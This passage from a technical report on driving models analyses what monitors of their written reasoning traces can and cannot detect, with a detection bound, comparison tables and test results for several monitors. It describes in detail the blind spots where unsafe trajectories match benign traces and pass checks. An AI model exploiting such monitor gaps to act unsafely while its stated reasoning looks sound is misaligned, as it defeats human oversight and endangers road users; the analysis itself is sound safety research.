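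The traces were least reliable for manoeuvres that depend on other traffic. The researchers accepted 61 of 75 traces about keeping a lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, 6 of 13 about searching for a gap and 3 of 8 about yielding. They chose the scenes for variety, so these aren't the rates for ordinary driving.

A monitor that receives only the text would miss most of these faults, because "slow down for the red light" reads the same whether the light is red or green. The monitor in this section therefore receives the camera images as well as the text, but not the trajectory.

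The researchers judged 17 trajectories unsafe, 8 with faulty traces and 9 with traces they had accepted. A monitor that flagged every faulty trace would still miss those 9. It would also flag 42 of the 133 safe trajectories.

### The limit on detection

How well a monitor can tell unsafe plans from safe ones by reading their traces depends on how much those traces differ. For one kind of scene, such as the approach to an occupied crossing, let P(c) be the probability that the model writes trace c when its trajectory is safe, and Q(c) the probability when the trajectory has a particular fault, such as late braking. A monitor raises an alarm for some set A of traces. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), the share of safe plans it flags, and its detection rate is Q(A), the share of faulty plans it flags.

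The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that any set of traces can have:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(c) − P(c)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trace in common. It follows directly that

Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

So the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. This holds whether the monitor is a keyword search, a large language model or a human expert, and even if it makes some decisions at random.

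If a fault leaves the distribution of traces unchanged, the monitor flags faulty plans at the same rate as safe ones. A monitor that flags 5% of safe plans then also flags 5% of faulty ones, which is no better than flagging plans at random.

The table gives an invented example in which late braking changes the traces slightly.

| Trace at an occupied crossing | Plans that brake in time | Plans that brake late |
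|---|---|---|
| "slow down for the pedestrian" | 80% | 70% |
| "slow down for the crossing" | 15% | 15% |
| "keep speed" | 5% | 15% |

The total variation distance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 10) = 10 percentage points, so no monitor of the trace can have a detection rate more than 10 points above its false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags "keep speed" catches 15% of the late-braking plans and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. If it also flags "slow down for the crossing", it catches 30% but raises false alarms on 20%.

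Faults are also rare, which makes a small difference even less useful. If one plan in 1,000 brakes late, then 100,000 plans include 100 that brake late. Flagging every plan that contains "keep speed" catches 15 of them and produces about 5,000 false alarms.

No number of traces can reveal a deviation that leaves their distribution unchanged. But if late braking makes "keep speed" three times as likely, a long record of drives will eventually show the change.

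The comparison has to be between similar scenes. Unsafe plans may be more common in merges, so a monitor could do better than random flagging by flagging every trace with the word "merge". It would then detect difficult scenes without distinguishing a safe merge from an unsafe one.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which concerns written reasoning more generally, gives a lower bound on the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) that a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy.

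### When perception fails, the words often change

The traces differ a great deal for some faults. *Lost in Fog* tests an alarm that goes off whenever Alpamayo-R1's trace for a degraded image differs from its trace for the clean image. The alarm caught 64.7% of the cases in which the trajectory moved by more than 5 m, with false alarms in 10.2% of the rest. The total variation distance for these pairs of traces must therefore be at least the difference between the two rates, 54.5 points.

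Fog and noise can change both the model's words and its motion, because both depend on what the model perceives. In one example, the model stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead and wrote that no road user needed its attention. If a monitor could still detect the vehicle, that statement would justify an alarm.

A car on the road has no clean image for comparison. *Lost in Fog* suggests comparing traces from successive moments instead, but doesn't test this. With the heaviest noise, the detection rate was 63.3% and the false-alarm rate rose to 27.1%. The 5 m threshold may represent a smaller deviation than it suggests, because the formula appears to combine the shifts at all 64 waypoints into one number. If so, 5 m corresponds to about 0.6 m per waypoint, and many of the cases may have been harmless.

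In the remaining 35.3% of the large shifts, the trace did not change. A monitor is even less likely to detect a fault that arises after the model has perceived the scene correctly and made a sensible decision, because there is then no error in either that could appear in the trace.

### Undetected deviations by quantity

Deviations of this kind are ordinary errors in execution or side effects of training. A monitor of the trace can't detect them, even when the model isn't hiding anything, because the plan doesn't include the quantity that went wrong.

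The table sorts them by that quantity. In the first two rows, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 50 m from a stationary queue.

| Quantity | Trace | Safer execution | More dangerous execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking strength | "stop behind the queue" | brakes at 2.5 m/s² and stops 5 m short | brakes at 2 m/s² and reaches the queue at 5 m/s |
| Braking onset | "stop behind the queue" | starts at once and needs 2.25 m/s² | starts after 2.5 s and needs 9 m/s² |
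| Choice of gap | "yield, then merge left" | enters 65 m ahead of the following car | enters 15 m ahead of it |
| Sideways clearance | "nudge left to pass the cyclist" | leaves 1.5 m | leaves 0.5 m |
| Steady bias | "follow the lead vehicle" | usually stays 2 s behind | usually stays 1 s behind |

The car plans again about ten times a second, so if one plan brakes too gently, the next may correct the error by braking harder. The error becomes dangerous if it persists. After one second at a steady 15 m/s, the car must brake at 3.2 m/s² to stop in time, and after two seconds it must brake at 5.6 m/s². The model could write the same correct trace at every step until the car can no longer stop in time.

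The choice of gap is harder to reverse once the car has crossed the lane line. The traces are also weak at describing gaps, as the low acceptance rates for yielding and gap-searching show. A monitor may therefore flag safe merges that the trace describes wrongly and miss unsafe merges that it describes correctly.

Two examples from *Drive the Thoughts* show how much sideways movement "nudge" can cover. In one, the car moved 1.5 m, from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it. In the other, it moved 3.2 m, from 1.8 m right to 1.4 m left. The annotators reasonably accepted both as nudges, since the car stayed in its lane. But the difference of 1.7 m is about the width of a small car, and it could determine whether the car hits a cyclist or an oncoming van.

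### A following gap that is always too short

A steady bias differs from the other deviations because no single drive has to look dangerous. For example, a model might write "follow the lead vehicle" and stay two seconds behind at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a gap of 50 m. After retraining, it might write the same words in the same scenes but stay one second behind, a gap of 25 m.

As long as the vehicle ahead drives smoothly, neither gap leads to a collision. But the outcomes differ if it brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, and the car behind responds after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². With these values from the merge example, the RSS formula requires a gap of 38 m. The car that started 50 m behind stops with 12 m to spare, while the one that started 25 m behind hits the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

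Such emergencies are rare, so the shorter gap may cause no harm for thousands of kilometres. It may even raise scores on tests that reward progress.

Training can change a model's trajectories without changing its traces. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a human annotator compared the traces that Alpamayo models produced on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often got closer to the human driver's even where the traces hadn't changed in substance or had got worse. The study didn't look for shrinking gaps, and the changes it describes were mostly beneficial. But if training can improve trajectories without changing the traces, it could presumably also make them worse in ways its rewards don't measure.

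Such a bias would be easy to find in a record of measured gaps. Suppose the average gap varies between journeys with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The mean over 100 independent journeys then has a standard error of 0.05 seconds, so a drop from two seconds to one would be unmistakable, and a drop of 0.2 seconds would probably be detectable too. A monitor could not detect either drop from the traces of the same journeys if the distribution of traces hadn't changed.

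### What three monitors can catch

A label-matching monitor also receives the planned trajectory and checks whether it fits the stated action. A gap-measuring monitor does all of this and tracks the road users its sensors detect. It predicts their movement and calculates gaps and time to collision (TTC) along the planned trajectory. The table shows what each monitor could catch if it worked perfectly.

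| Fault | Trace-reading | Label-matching | Gap-measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace leaves out a visible pedestrian | yes | yes | yes |
| Stated decision is dangerous | yes | yes | yes |
| Trajectory contradicts the stated action | no | yes | yes |
| Right action, but braking too gentle or too late | no | no | if it perceives the obstacle |
| Merge into too small a gap | no | no | if it can see behind the car |
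| Following at 1 s instead of 2 s | no | no | if its minimum is above 1 s |
| Pedestrian behind a parked van | no | no | no |

Label matching adds one row, and measuring gaps adds most of the rest. The measurements don't depend on the trace, though the trace may help the monitor identify which vehicle the car is meant to follow.

*Drive the Thoughts* tests several monitors on the 100 plans with acceptable traces, 9 of which were unsafe, and on 15 unsafe plans that the researchers picked from hazardous scenes. The middle row of the next table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that judged whether trace and trajectory agreed. It received the car's distance from the lane's centre at each point, which helped it distinguish a bend in the road from a lane change.

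| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Flagged in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching by fixed rules | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Language model with lane positions | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Two-second headway rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |

Matching labels by fixed rules flagged 22% of the unsafe plans and 22% of the safe ones, so it did no better than chance on this sample. The language model did much better, flagging 78% of the unsafe plans and 20% of the safe ones, but nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise estimate.

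The language model flagged all seven unsafe plans whose trajectories contradicted their traces. The other two unsafe plans matched their traces, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. In the hazardous scenes, 5 of the 15 unsafe plans matched their traces. This is the best direct evidence that a real model's plans can deviate unsafely while still matching their traces.

The headway rule did poorly, but it is a crude version of a gap-measuring monitor. It raises an alarm if any road user is inside a region that extends ahead of the car by the distance it covers in two seconds. The region widens by up to 6 m on each side, so it can include cars in neighbouring lanes that pose no danger. The rule doesn't use the planned trajectory or the closing speed, and it ignores everything behind the car. *Drive the Thoughts* doesn't test a monitor that predicts gaps along the planned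 path, and its published counts don't show whether the headway rule caught either of the two plans that consistency checks must miss.

The language model also had no information about other vehicles, so it couldn't properly check a trace such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle". A smaller model in the same role rejected one such plan because the car sped up from 9.3 to 10.2 m/s, although the annotators considered the plan consistent and safe.

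The monitor's speed also matters. The fixed rules took 2 milliseconds per plan. A large language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds when given the lane positions, and a car at 15 m/s travels 56 m in that time. A model that picks from a list of scores instead of writing text took about a tenth of a second and also flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans, but it raised 38 false alarms.

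### Correcting the trajectory directly

A system that measures gaps can also use the result to change the trajectory. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, describe ReflectDrive, which checks and repairs its path before the car follows it. It represents positions as points on a grid and works as follows:

1. The model proposes three possible end points and fills in a trajectory to each.
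2. A program scores the trajectories and keeps the best one.
3. A safety check finds the earliest waypoint at which the car would cause a collision or leave the drivable area.
4. The program searches nearby grid points for a safer position and fixes the waypoint there.
5. The model fills in the surrounding path again, so that the trajectory stays smooth.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the check finds no problem or the system has used ten rounds. Most problems take one to three.

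ReflectDrive's procedure doesn't depend on a verbal label, so it can correct deviations that a label would permit. For example, if a car is slowing down but would still hit the vehicle ahead, ReflectDrive can make it slow down more.

Li and colleagues tested the system on the NAVSIM benchmark. All the scores are out of 100.

| Version | Avoiding collisions | Staying in the drivable area | Time to collision |
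|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Correction, assuming others keep their speed | 97.7 | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| Correction, knowing others' recorded movements | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

The correction keeps the car on the road very well, since the edge of the road doesn't move. It helps much less with other traffic when it relies on the assumption that everyone else continues at the same speed. The scores come close to a human driver's only when the system is given the others' future movements, which are not available to a car on a real road. A monitor that measures gaps has the same weakness, because its warnings depend on its predictions.

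The result also depends on which collisions the safety check counts against the ego car. As Li and colleagues describe it, these are collisions in which the car's front hits something or the car hits a stationary object. When the ego car merges 15 m ahead of a faster car, the faster car hits it from behind, so the check would apparently find no fault. ReflectDrive also couldn't detect the approaching car, because its cameras face forwards and to the front sides.

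Time to collision (TTC) affects only the score used to choose between trajectories, not the safety check. A trajectory passes if its TTC stays above a threshold such as 2 seconds. A car following another at the same speed has no TTC because the gap isn't closing, so following one second behind can get the same mark as following two seconds behind. Progress along the route has as much weight as TTC, so the score could even favour the shorter gap.

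ReflectDrive writes no reasoning trace. If a developer added this kind of correction to a model that writes one, the trace would describe the plan before the correction. A monitor that read "keep speed" might then raise an alarm about a car that was already going to brake.

### A crossing hidden by a parked van

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor that measures gaps can only measure gaps to objects in the sensors' view. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) towards a crossing, and a parked van hides the pavement on one side. The car's trace is "slow down for the crossing". After another 54 m, when the car is 8 m away, a pedestrian will step out from behind the van.

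The car arrives at that point doing 9.5 m/s if it slows at 0.5 m/s², and 5 m/s if it slows at 1.1 m/s². Zheng and colleagues' rule for DriveMA labels both "decelerate", since both rates exceed its cut-off of 0.448 m/s².

Once the pedestrian appears, the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

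- from 9.5 m/s: 9.5 × 0.5 + 9.5² / 14 = 11.2 m
- from 5 m/s: 5 × 0.5 + 5² / 14 = 4.3 m

The slower car stops 3.7 m short of the pedestrian. The faster car hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) unless one of them moves aside.

None of the three monitors gives a reason to prefer the slower plan. The trace fits the scene, the trajectory fits the trace, and no pedestrian is visible whose distance a program could measure. ReflectDrive's check would also pass both plans, and its progress reward could favour the faster one. The version that uses everyone's recorded movements might catch the problem, but only because the recording includes what happens next.

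A better trace would help a little. If the model wrote "slow down because the van may hide a pedestrian", a reader would know it had considered the danger. A monitor could also raise an alarm when a trace leaves out an obvious hidden area. But driving at 9.5 m/s would still be consistent with the trace about the van.

### Speed limits for hidden areas

A developer could reply by giving the monitor another rule. Wherever the sensors can't see, it assumes that a pedestrian might step out, and requires the car to go slowly enough to stop. With reaction time ρ, braking rate b and distance d to the place where the pedestrian could appear, the stopping distance is at most d if

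v ≤ b · (√(ρ² + 2d/b) − ρ)

For the car at the van, the limit is 7.6 m/s. Only the plan that arrives at 9.5 m/s breaks it, so the monitor can now tell that plan from the one that arrives at 5 m/s. This is a good reply to the example because the monitor only has to recognise that the van blocks its view, not detect the pedestrian.

The right limit depends a great deal on the assumptions, however.

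| Distance to the pedestrian (m) | Reaction time (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 7 | 7.6 m/s (28 km/h) |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 5.7 m/s (20 km/h) |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) |

The last row is the hardest to deal with because, on a street with parked cars along both sides, somebody could step out almost anywhere, perhaps only 2 m ahead. A car that always allowed for this would have to drive at 10 km/h or less, and most drivers behind it would soon lose patience. Driving farther from the parked cars helps because the car and the pedestrian can see each other sooner, but a narrow street may not have room.

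Developers therefore have to decide which hidden pedestrians the limit should cover. They might assume that people walk rather than run into the road, or apply the strictest limit only near crossings and schools. As with RSS, the guarantee fails if someone behaves worse than the rule assumes.

The limit also applies to a speed at a particular place, so checking it requires the trajectory. A monitor of the trace could apply the limit only if the plan included the speed, as in "pass the van at no more than 7 m/s", and even then it could not verify that the trajectory complied.
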